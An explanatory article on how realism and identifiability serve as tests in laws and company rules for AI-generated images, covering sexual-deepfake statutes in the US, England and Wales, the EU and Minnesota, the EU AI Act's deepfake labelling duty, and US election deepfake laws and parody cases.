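# Realism and identifiability as tests in content rules for generative AI

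## What do realism and identifiability mean as tests for AI-generated content?

Generative AI systems make images, video and speech from a written request, an existing picture or both. Legislatures, online platforms and the companies that build these systems restrict some of the output, and many of their rules depend on its realism and identifiability. Realism, also called photorealism, is the degree to which an image, video or voice could pass for a recording of something real. Identifiability is whether someone can recognise a depicted person as a particular real individual. The features that make recognition possible, usually a face or a voice, are that person's likeness. A deepfake, in ordinary use, is a convincing fake recording of a real person, so it has both properties, though statutes define the word in several ways.

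A subject-matter rule, by contrast, depends on what an image depicts, such as nudity or gore, regardless of its style or who appears in it. Most company policies mix the two approaches. The safety tests in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm and politics, which are all subjects, while "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" fall into a residual category with religious satire. Yet the new danger OpenAI describes for this model is heightened realism, which could make deepfakes more convincing.

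### The four test images

A picture of a politician accepting an envelope of cash can show a real or an invented politician, and it can look like a photograph or a cartoon. Combining these options gives four pictures, referred to below as the four test images.

| | Photo-like | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| Real politician | Realistic and identifiable | Identifiable only |
| Invented politician | Realistic only | Neither |

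A rule that requires both realism and identifiability covers one of these four pictures, and a rule that requires either covers three. A subject-matter rule against showing bribery covers all four, including the cartoon of no identifiable person, which is the kind of image editorial cartoonists routinely draw.

The hard cases are the two mixed ones. The cartoon of the real politician implicates an actual person in a crime, but nobody would take it for evidence. The photo-like picture of the invented politician could pass for evidence but implicates no one in particular, at least until somebody adds a caption. Most deepfake scholarship leaves out invented people. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 academic papers. They found that 95.3% of the papers described moving one identity onto another and 5.9%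 described wholly artificial people (a paper could count under both).

Some rules apply because the person is invented. New York requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", and *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026) explains that the state's definition covers only digital humans whom viewers could not recognise as an identifiable real person. In an advertisement, the definition could cover a picture of the invented politician but would not cover a generated image of the real one.

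### What counts as realistic

People use "realistic" for at least three different properties. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) separates them in its instructions for people rating generated images. Photorealism, in the paper's narrow sense, means that an image looks like a camera produced it, with matching lighting, skin texture and depth of field. Naturalness means that bodies and physics are correct, for example that a hand has the right number of fingers. Plausibility means that the scene could actually happen, so an image of a unicorn can be photorealistic but not plausible.

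The bribe picture can fail in the same ways. Suppose it shows the real politician taking the envelope with a six-fingered hand, or while standing on the Moon without a spacesuit. Both versions have a photographic style. A hurried viewer may miss the extra finger and believe the first, but hardly anyone will believe the second. A rule based on photographic style would cover the Moon picture even though a rule meant to prevent deception has little reason to.

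Researchers differ in which of these senses they use. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) classes imagery as photorealistic if it imitates the exactness of a photograph or film, even if the scene is set in an impossible time or place. Giakoumoglou and colleagues told their raters to penalise such scenes heavily. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) defined generated images as more photorealistic the worse people are at telling them from real photographs. Under that definition, realism depends on the viewer's attention as well as on the picture. Kamali and colleagues point to the fake images of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket and of Donald Trump's arrest, which went viral in March 2023 despite distorted hands and faces, and shadows that matched nothing in the scene.

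Looking authentic is also different from resembling something that exists. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, read the European Union's AI Act as requiring both, so its definition of a deep fake excludes a photorealistic unicorn. They add that photographs are themselves an unreliable standard of authenticity. Some Samsung phones add texture to pictures of the Moon, and Google's Best Take replaces faces in a group photo with better ones from other shots. A picture of the politician at a fundraiser could therefore be partly synthetic even if nobody meant to fake anything.

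### Who has to recognise the person

Whether a person is identifiable depends on who is looking. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reviewed court disputes over likeness going back to 1858 and concluded that a consensus of viewers determines whether a likeness is identifiable, since no single objective trait does. That leaves open which viewers count. The general public can recognise a prime minister, but only neighbours, colleagues and a few voters may recognise a town councillor.

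Experiments on face perception show that people identify familiar faces more reliably than unfamiliar ones. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* recounts a 2011 study in which Jenkins and colleagues asked people to sort photographs of Dutch celebrities by identity. Dutch participants, who knew the faces, sorted them perfectly into two people, while British participants, who didn't, split a single person into several. *More than a sum of parts* describes a similar gap with poor-quality CCTV images. Participants who knew the people on screen matched them to photographs with around 90% accuracy, and strangers did significantly worse with the same images. A moderator who has never met the councillor would have the same difficulty as the strangers.

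Identifiability often depends on recognition by acquaintances rather than by the public. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 items of AI-generated sexual imagery that users posted on the forum 4chan over 41 days. By their count, 55.8% depicted non-celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Part of the increase is probably due to the choice of site, because some earlier work examined a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets. Even so, a rule covering only publicly known faces would have missed more than half of this material.

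Software can also identify people in images, and it makes different mistakes than people do. Cui and colleagues first used a single Google Gemini model to pick out the celebrities, but it often mistook ordinary people for famous ones. Adding a second model to check the first brought accuracy to 88% on 100 hand-labelled images. With caricatures, software used to have the opposite problem of missing likenesses that people can see. *WebCaricature* (2017) notes that people recognise exaggerated drawings easily, but that the drawings were difficult for the face-recognition software of the time. On Meding and Sorge's reading of the AI Act, an image is not a deepfake if only an algorithm classifies it as an existing person.

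A drawing can identify someone better than a photo-like picture can. In a user study for *CariGANs* (2018), participants saw a caricature and picked the matching person from five portrait photographs. They did best with hand-drawn caricatures, better than with the photo-like output of an image-translation program. Choosing among five faces is easier than naming someone unprompted, but the result still shows that the cartoon of the real politician may easily pass the identifiability test.

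*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined the law of England and Wales and of the United States and found no guidance on how similar an image must be to its target. It also found none on which features count (tattoos and skin marks can identify people too) or on whether an automated tool has to agree with a human investigator.

### How a real person gets into the picture

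The simplest way to generate an identifiable person is to name someone in a text prompt whose likeness the model learned in training. Bariach and colleagues call a model's capacity to produce a particular person's likeness from its training alone "indexical sufficiency". Models are more likely to have this capacity for public figures, because public datasets contain many labelled pictures of them. The invented politician comes from a prompt that names no one, but the result may still resemble a real person by accident. Mai and colleagues cite a study of six synthetic face datasets in which a similarity measure matched generated faces to real training faces in all six. Human reviewers then found that some of the matches were false, including some with no visible face.

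To depict a private person, the user normally has to supply the likeness, for example by uploading a photograph for editing. The model may replace a selected region (inpainting) or redraw the whole picture in another visual style (style transfer). A face swap instead transfers a person's face onto another image or video. Because these methods can carry the real person's features directly into the output, identity is less often in doubt than with a face generated from scratch. Style transfer can also remove realism while leaving the person identifiable, as when it turns a photograph of a real politician into a cartoon that viewers still recognise.

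The remaining route is a small add-on model, a file of extra weights that a user trains on pictures of one person, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and runs alongside a general image model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models of identifiable people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Making one can take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with under 10,000 followers, so add-ons let a general model depict private people whose likenesses it could not otherwise produce.

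### Where a rule can act

A rule can apply to the training data, the prompt, the upload, the output or the distribution of the finished picture, and whoever applies it has different information at each stage. A developer filtering training data can remove explicit pictures or personal information but cannot foresee what users will request. A prompt may contain the politician's name and the word "photograph", but there is no picture yet to judge. An upload shows a face, often without a name. The output shows the style and subject, but not whether the person exists. Once the picture circulates, there is also a caption, an audience and perhaps a complaint from the politician.

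OpenAI applies safeguards at several of these points in its image system. It filters training data, checks the text request with a language model, and uses a separate monitor to examine uploaded pictures and the finished image. It also attaches provenance marks, which tell anyone who sees the image later that it came from AI. The *Sora 2* system card, for OpenAI's video generator, describes a launch restriction on uploaded images that feature a photorealistic person. This restriction depends on realism but not identifiability, so OpenAI does not need to work out who the person is.

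Developers of open-weight models, which users download and run on their own machines, have fewer options. Mai and colleagues point out that these developers can no longer see how a model is used once someone has downloaded it. Checks on prompts, uploads and outputs then depend on the user, and outside control shifts towards the sites that host models and the platforms where pictures spread.

The best point to apply a rule also depends on when the harm happens. Bariach and colleagues give an example close to the bribe picture. A misleading image of a politician may do no harm while the user who made it keeps it private, but may severely harm democratic processes once it spreads. They argue that some sexual and child-safety harms can begin when the content is generated. Only actors further upstream, such as developers and the companies running the systems, can prevent those harms.

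### Consent and age

Neither test measures whether the person agreed. The real politician might license a photo-like bribe scene for a satirical film, and an enemy might post an identical picture, equally realistic and identifiable, as news. *Consent as Continuing Governance* therefore treats permission as a separate question from authenticity and origin, and one whose answer can change over time, since a licence may cover one use and lapse before the next. In its pilot, AI systems tracked licences reliably when the researchers stated a rule. But in some runs they treated a provenance record marking a real person's likeness as AI-generated as if it removed the need for that person's permission. Viewers can learn from an accurate label that the bribe never took place, but they still won't know whether the politician agreed to appear.

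Some philosophers would make permission the central question. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that a deepfake can wrong someone without harming them, because it usurps their authority over how others use their image. He allows artistic depiction but objects to algorithmic simulation that exploits a person's biometric features. This distinction depends on how an image uses the person, which need not match how realistic it looks. A cartoonist's drawing of the politician seems acceptable on this view, but a cartoon generated from the politician's photographs is harder to classify.

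Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate images of an adult that someone makes or shares without that adult's consent. Mai and colleagues note that NCII requires a real, identifiable person. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is defined by age instead, and consent can never make it lawful. Some legal definitions of CSAM cover a wholly synthetic child, so an image can fail the identifiability test and still be illegal. Age is also hard to apply to invented people because they have no date of birth, so a rule can rely only on how old the figure appears to be.

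## Do laws against sexual deepfakes require realism, identifiability or both?

The main laws on sexual deepfakes of adults require both realism and identifiability. They cover an image only if it looks authentic and other people can recognise the person in it. If the four test images were intimate instead of political, these laws would cover only the photo-like picture of a real person.

Legislatures have worded the two tests differently and applied them to different acts. US federal law punishes people who publish a fake. England and Wales also punish people who make one or ask for one. The European Union and Minnesota regulate the tools used to make fakes. The wording matters most for borderline images, such as a convincing fake labeled "AI-generated".

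### United States: indistinguishable from an authentic image

The TAKE IT DOWN Act (*Public Law 119–12*), which became US law on May 19, 2025, has separate offences for authentic intimate images and "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable individual, made or altered with software or other technological means. It must also be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole.

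The standard is that of an ordinary viewer, so it shouldn't matter that the victim's partner can see that the body is wrong. But "indistinguishable", read literally, is a strict test. A fake can fool many people despite visible errors, as the Pope Francis pictures did, and a defendant could argue that a reasonable person would have noticed such an error. The phrase "as a whole" helps the prosecution when the flaw is small, such as a badly drawn finger, but may help the defence when it is large, such as an impossible setting.

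The identity test is broader. An identifiable individual is someone who appears "in whole or in part" in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic is displayed in connection with it. Congress gave a unique birthmark as an example. The person need not be famous or recognizable to any particular number of people, so a town councillor known only to neighbours can qualify.

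The case is harder when only a name identifies the person, as when someone posts a generated body with no visible face and writes the councillor's name underneath. The words "in connection with" suggest that the identifying feature can appear beside the image, as in an ordinary portrait posted alongside it. But a name is not obviously a "characteristic" in the way a face or a birthmark is.

Passing both tests is still not enough for a conviction. For an authentic image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. A fabricated scene has no such moment, so for forgeries the corresponding question is whether the person consented to publication. The other conditions are the same for both offences:

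- The person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The content is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The first of these conditions is hard to apply to forgeries. If someone fabricates a new scene showing an adult performer, she never did what the image shows, but a defendant might argue that she had already exposed her body commercially.

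The federal offence covers knowingly publishing a forgery, but not making one and keeping it. According to Bailie's briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (2026), the Act also covers threats to publish, and the maximum sentence is two years. Some states go further. Texas has criminalised producing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, and Florida has criminalised generating or soliciting an altered sexual depiction of an identifiable person.

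The Act also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Moderators often have to meet this deadline for reports about people they have never seen. The requirement took effect in May 2026, a year after the criminal provisions, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

A second federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue over digital forgeries instead of relying on prosecutors and regulators. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in January 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives. Because it also uses the term "digital forgery", victims who sue would face much the same argument about realism.

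### England and Wales: appears to be a photograph or film

In England and Wales, the realism test is whether an image appears to be a photograph or film. The College of Policing, the professional body for the police, says the sharing offences, in force since 31 January 2024, cover an intimate photograph or film "of, or appearing to be of", someone. Because this wording covers both real and fake images, a prosecutor who cannot establish whether a picture is real should have an easier task than an American prosecutor, who has to choose between two offences with different elements.

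The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult and of requesting one. According to Holder, a partner at the law firm Kangs, the image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, but it must not be only a photograph or film of them. It must also appear to be of an adult and to show the person in an intimate state.

This test is probably easier to satisfy than the American one, because a picture with a six-fingered hand can still appear to be a photograph. The words "or to include" may widen it further. A collage that places a real photograph of someone's face on a plainly drawn body would fail the American test, because nobody would mistake the whole for an authentic picture, but it includes a photograph of the person. It is debatable whether the collage also appears to show that person in an intimate state.

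The creation offence has fewer other conditions than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Bailie describes it as intentionally creating or soliciting the image without the person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Prosecutors do not have to prove publication or harm. She sees the offence as part of a wider move towards offences based on consent, for which the offender's motive is irrelevant.

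A court trying the requesting offence may have no image to examine. Before the bill became law, the Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* noted that a request could consist of conduct alone, such as agreeing to an offer or meeting its conditions. Someone could therefore commit the offence without saying or writing anything. The court would have to decide from the circumstances whether the person wanted something that looked like a photograph. That is simple if the offer came from a service advertising realistic results, but less so if it came from an artist who works in several styles. Only magistrates' courts, the lower criminal courts, can try the creating and requesting offences, which keeps the available sentences short.

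In 2022 the Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that the criminal law cover altered images when someone shares them. It did not recommend a creation offence because it doubted that making an image and keeping it private was harmful enough to justify one. Parliament later kept the photographic limit but made creating the images an offence.

The law has since been extended to the tools used to make these images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published on 15 October, is guidance for police on new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which cover "nudification" tools that produce fake intimate images of people. The new offences use the same term, "purported intimate image", so a program that could only produce drawings would presumably fall outside them.

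Other countries punish still more acts. According to Bailie, South Korea punishes creating such images with up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching them with up to three. The Netherlands criminalises production and possession. Canada's offence covers distribution and certain threats, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

### European Union: a credible depiction of the person

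The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added sexual deepfakes to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the AI practices the EU bans outright. The new point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of such a person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The person's consent lifts the ban only if it is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and relates to that particular generation or manipulation.

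Recital 12 explains what "realistic" means. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves. Under recital 12, an image is realistic if it depicts the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner". The surrounding scene need not be realistic, and the depiction need not completely match the person's actual appearance or voice. The definition excludes cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body.

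The EU test therefore applies to the person depicted, while the American test applies to the whole picture. If a lifelike intimate image showed a politician on the Moon, the background would be irrelevant in the EU, but a defendant in the United States could argue that no reasonable viewer would take the whole picture for authentic. The EU's approach is better suited to sexual deepfakes, because a viewer who knows the setting is false still sees a believable version of the politician's body.

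The exclusion for impossible bodies is less clear. It plainly covers a human head on a cartoon animal. Read literally, it could also cover an otherwise lifelike body with an extra finger, which would let providers escape the ban whenever their systems made anatomical mistakes. Recital 12 seems aimed at style, but the text doesn't distinguish an intended impossibility from a technical error.

Article 5 and recital 12 treat identifiability in much less detail. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, they don't list the features that can identify someone, and they don't specify who has to recognise the person. But the EU ban includes audio, whereas the American definition covers only visual depictions and the English one only photographs and film. A cloned voice can therefore bring material under the EU ban even without any images.

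The ban's subject matter is also limited to exposed intimate parts, which recital 12 lists, and sexually explicit activity. A realistic image of a partly undressed person falls outside the ban if it shows neither, even if the person is easy to recognise and objected. Under paragraph 1b, changes that do not increase exposure or alter the nature of the sexual activity do not count as manipulation. Brightening an existing intimate picture or replacing its background is therefore not covered, although sharing the result may still be a crime under national law.

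The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. In *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced draft guidelines for interpreting it, open for comment until 8 January 2027. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

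### Applying the tests to a tool

A court can look at a finished picture and decide whether it is realistic. But a general image generator can produce both lawful and unlawful pictures, so a rule for tools needs a way to judge the generator by the pictures it could produce.

Paragraph 1a of Article 5 sets two tests for providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market. A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to make the prohibited material. A provider of a general system breaks it only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. One strange result from an unusual prompt would not normally be enough.

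The ban applies only to intimate content that is realistic and depicts an identifiable person, so a provider could in principle comply by removing any one of these elements. It could block nudity, refuse to depict real people, or allow real people only in cartoon form. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A service whose purpose is to make intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

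The phrase "significant technical modification" will matter for models that people download. Training an add-on model of a particular person is a modification, and until recently it required some expertise, but it is hard to call it significant if ready-made software automates most of the process. The developer of an open-weight model has to guard against such add-ons before release if regulators treat them as foreseeable misuse, but if they count as significant modifications, responsibility passes mainly to whoever makes or supplies the add-on.

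The ban covers users, or "deployers", only when they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so accidental output does not count. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so if someone at home makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague, that is mainly a matter for national criminal law. A separate EU directive on violence against women sets minimum criminal standards for sharing such images, and Bailie gives June 2027 as the deadline for member states to comply.

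Rules about tools can also cover cases where nobody has made an image yet. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They counted 50 members, 46 of them women, as depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images were live for only eight of them. Another category covered 22 members who appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography or official portrait.

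The headline figure, about one in six women members, therefore covers much more than deepfakes. Some entries were search records for content that may never have existed. But the gateway pages show a limit of image-based tests, because they identify their targets by name and contain no fake to assess for realism. A law that requires a finished image does not cover these pages, and Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the new ban to gateway sites.

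Minnesota's HF 1606 also regulates access to nudification tools. As introduced in 2025, the bill barred those who control a website, app or other service from letting people use it to "nudify" an image. Under its definition, the output had to both show an intimate part that was absent from an original image of an identifiable individual and be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belonged to that individual. This realism test concerned what viewers would believe about the person, not whether the picture could be an authentic photograph.

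### Three borderline cases

The table shows how the wording of each law applies to three images of an adult who has not consented. Each image shows intimate parts, and the law's other conditions, such as publication or harm, are assumed to be met. The Minnesota column uses the 2025 text of the bill.

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | England and Wales | EU ban | Minnesota HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of a named adult | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if cartoonish; unclear if lifelike | Probably not covered |
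| Realistic image labelled as AI | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered | Unclear |
| Realistic body, face hidden, tattoo visible | Covered if the tattoo is distinctive | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The drawing fails the US test because anyone can distinguish it from an authentic image, and the English test because it does not appear to be a photograph. The name identifies the person but does not make the drawing more realistic. In the EU, the result depends on the drawing's style. A detailed, lifelike pencil drawing from an AI system may depict a body credibly even though nobody would mistake it for a photograph. Recital 12 exempts non-realistic artistic nudes but is less clear about realistic ones.

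Labelling a sexual deepfake as AI-generated removes much of the problem if the realism test is meant to prevent deception, but changes little if the test is meant to prevent the sexual exposure of a recognisable person. The EU definition fits the second purpose, because the face and body are just as credible with a label beside them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took the same view in the Commission's announcement when the ban began to apply, describing being transparent about such content as "not nearly enough".

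Under the American definition, the position of the label could matter. A caption leaves the image indistinguishable from an authentic one, but a large watermark across the picture is part of what a reasonable person sees when viewing it as a whole. A publisher could therefore argue that the watermarked image falls outside the definition. A court would have good reason to reject that defence, because otherwise anyone could publish forgeries freely by watermarking them, but the definition does not mention labels. The defence is weaker in England, because a picture that looks like a photograph still looks like one with a watermark.

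Minnesota's 2025 wording is the most exposed to this objection. Its test requires the viewer to believe that the body part belongs to the person, and a viewer who reads "AI-generated" has been told that it does not. A label that a user adds afterwards should make no difference, since the service has already produced the image, but a watermark that the service applies automatically might.

With the tattoo, the difficulty is identity rather than realism. The American definition covers this case best, since a distinctive tattoo is a "recognizable feature" much like a birthmark. The English and EU texts don't limit identification to the face, but they list no features. Mai and colleagues noted the lack of guidance on resemblance, which matters more here because a friend may recognise the design at once, while a police officer or moderator needs a reference photograph.

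The case becomes harder if the tattoo is missing as well. The image then shows an anonymous body, though its maker may have told others whom it represents. A different kind of test, used in the Australian state of New South Wales, could help here. As Bailie summarises it, the state's offence covers intimate material of a "simulated person" made without the consent of the real person it is meant to represent. Prosecutors could use messages, file names or prompts to show whom the maker had in mind, even if strangers would not recognise anyone. However, such a test may also cover images that nobody except the maker connects with the victim.

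### Why these laws exclude drawings and invented people

In recital 14, EU legislators explain that they limited the ban to keep it proportionate. They accept that it interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, which EU law allows only if the interference pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. They call the ban "closely tailored" because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempts consensual images, and requires an increase in nudity or explicitness. The ban is limited further for general-purpose systems, where it requires only reasonable and adequate measures.

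The identity limit follows from the harm that the legislators describe. Recital 11 refers to the victim's dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life, and an invented adult has none of these to protect. The realism limit is harder to justify, because a person can feel degraded by an explicit cartoon that every viewer knows is false, and recital 11 does not make the harm depend on deception. The better defence of the limit is that it leaves room for caricature and other art, in which exaggerated nudity has long served as political comment. On this view, the realism limit is a compromise between the victim's interests and free expression, and it will sometimes leave an injury without a remedy.

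The legislators did not make the same compromise in the neighbouring ban on child sexual abuse material. That ban, in point (bb), requires neither realism nor identifiability in its own wording and takes its definition of the material from an older directive.

American courts will examine similar limits under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to regulate speech because of its content. A state defending such a law usually has to show that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. Requiring realism and identifiability can help show that the law is narrow, because it excludes drawings and fictional people. These requirements do not settle whether a state may hold a company liable for what users do with a general tool, especially if most of the tool's output is lawful.

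In July 2026 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, challenged Minnesota's HF 1606 on First Amendment grounds. The court refused to issue a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have blocked enforcement of the law at the start of the case. To obtain one, a company generally has to show that it is likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. A court can refuse if either showing is missing, so the refusal does not establish that the law is constitutional.

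## When do laws against deception treat a synthetic image as a deepfake?

Laws against deception treat a synthetic image as a deepfake if viewers could mistake it for a record of something real. These laws are meant to protect the viewer, whereas laws on sexual deepfakes protect the person shown. A photo-like image of an invented person can therefore count as a deepfake under the European Union's labelling rules. American election laws mostly concern real candidates, and federal judges have blocked several of them for restricting too much political speech.

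### The EU's four criteria

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deep fake must disclose that it is artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide this definition into four criteria, and an image must meet all four to count as a deep fake. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

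The first criterion, resemblance, requires the image to be highly similar to its subject, though not identical. The user judges this by comparing the two and checking how many of the subject's distinctive features the image reproduces.

The European Commission reads the second criterion, that the subject exists, more broadly than its wording suggests. It is enough that the subject "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", because such content can also deceive people. Before the guidelines, Meding and Sorge had asked whether a generated face had to belong to a real person or only had to look sufficiently like real people. On the Commission's reading, the subject does not have to be identifiable, so the photo-like picture of the invented politician can be a deep fake.

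This broad reading stretches the word "existing" and makes the first criterion harder to apply. A user can compare a fake prime minister with the real one, but can compare an invented politician only with people in general. The Court of Justice could still prefer a narrower reading, but the broad one fits the purpose of the duty better, because a generated eyewitness describing a real explosion could mislead viewers even though none of them could recognise her.

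The third criterion lists the subjects that count, and several involve no people. "Entities" are animals and other living things, and "events" are realistic scenes. A picture of a product can qualify if it makes the product look better than it is.

The fourth criterion, false appearance, depends heavily on context. Photorealism makes an image more likely to be a deep fake but is not decisive, and the maker need not intend to deceive anyone. Cinema audiences expect artificial scenery, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors does not count as a deep fake. A fully AI-generated actor probably does, because the performance is essential to what the audience thinks it is seeing.

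The Commission also rejects an average-viewer test. If the foreseeable audience includes children, or older people with little experience of AI, it may be enough that the image would fool them. The user does not have to consider everyone who might see a repost. For an image in a company newsletter, for instance, the user considers the newsletter's expected readers.

### Impossible scenes and cartoons

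The Commission treats subjects as unrealistic if they defy physics or biology and "have no potential to mislead". Its examples include people flying without mechanical aids, dragons, and elephants driving cars. For the same reason, the politician standing on the Moon without a spacesuit would probably fall outside the labelling duty. The duty would probably still cover the six-fingered version, because it could fool a hurried viewer.

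By contrast, the Article 5 ban on sexual deepfakes applies even if the setting is unreal. The labelling duty can include the exception because viewers who already know that a scene is impossible learn little from a label.

Cartoons are usually outside the definition too. The Commission's example is an AI-generated cartoon version of an existing image of a historical event. Of the four test images, the labelling duty therefore covers only the two photo-like ones.

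### Ordinary photo editing

Meding and Sorge argue that the definition leaves too much room for disagreement about edited photographs. Every digital camera fills in missing colours and corrects faulty pixels, so there is no untouched original to compare an edited photo with. Their hardest example is the face-swapping in Google's Best Take, which can combine shots taken about ten seconds apart. The result is usually harmless, but if someone had stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at their expense, the edited picture would show them joining in. Meding and Sorge think such a photo may well be a deep fake.

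They are less worried about Samsung's enhanced Moon pictures, which still show the actual Moon. But the same feature could produce a deep fake if it misidentified another object as the Moon and added lunar detail to it.

Meding and Sorge's sharpest criticism is of a neighbouring duty in Article 50(2), which requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the output. It exempts systems that assist with "standard editing" and systems that do not substantially alter the input data or its meaning. To test the second exemption, Meding and Sorge edited one photograph in two ways, adding a pistol in one version and slightly changing the brightness around a hand in the other. The average change per pixel was identical. Because the exemption applies if either the data or the meaning is substantially unchanged, a provider could argue that the pistol picture qualifies. They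 want legislators to delete the part about data. They are less concerned about the definition of a deep fake itself, and expect authorities and courts to find sensible answers in individual cases.

Under the Commission's guidelines, removing a passer-by, adjusting the lighting or making cosmetic changes may be too minor to create a deep fake, but substantially changing the background of a news photograph may create one. The context of use therefore matters more than the editing tool. Meding and Sorge mention software with a slider for slimming a person's torso. Slimming someone in a staff portrait is probably a cosmetic change, but doing so in the "after" picture of a diet advertisement would misrepresent the product's effect.

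### American election laws

Several American states restrict deepfakes in election campaigns, and their laws usually depend on what a reasonable person would believe. California's AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Hawaii's Act 191 covered media that would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe that the depicted person said or did what was shown. Minnesota's criminal statute similarly covers fakes that are realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe.

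The California test concerns whether the recording seems authentic, while the Hawaii test concerns whether the event seems to have happened. If an advertisement used an obviously synthetic voice to read out a remark that a candidate never made, nobody would take it for an authentic recording, but listeners might well believe the candidate made the remark.

Hawaii's definition required a message to depict an individual and to support or oppose a candidate or ballot question. But California's law also covered fake voting machines, ballots and polling places, so a convincing video of ballots going into a shredder could have violated it without showing a person.

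Both laws required more than realism. In California the content also had to be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election. In Hawaii the distributor had to disregard the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. These conditions caused much of the laws' trouble in court.

### Parody and the reasonable reader

The leading American case on parody of public figures is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). *Hustler* had printed a mock advertisement containing an invented, humiliating interview with the preacher Jerry Falwell. A jury rejected his libel claim because readers could not reasonably have taken the piece as factual, but awarded him damages for emotional distress.

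The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The justices thought "outrageousness" was too subjective a standard for political debate, which has long included cruel cartoons.

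Falwell's case was simple in that nobody was likely to believe the advertisement. But a parody with a cloned voice can convince people who don't know the context, even if it is funny to those who do. If a law treats content as deceptive whenever a reasonable person might believe it, the law will also cover some successful parodies.

### The court challenges

Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr Reagan", brought this problem to court in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In July 2024 he published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled the video as parody, but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it, according to an account by Kohls's lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed AB 2839 and a companion bill that September. Two weeks later, Judge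 John Mendez blocked AB 2839, writing that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024).

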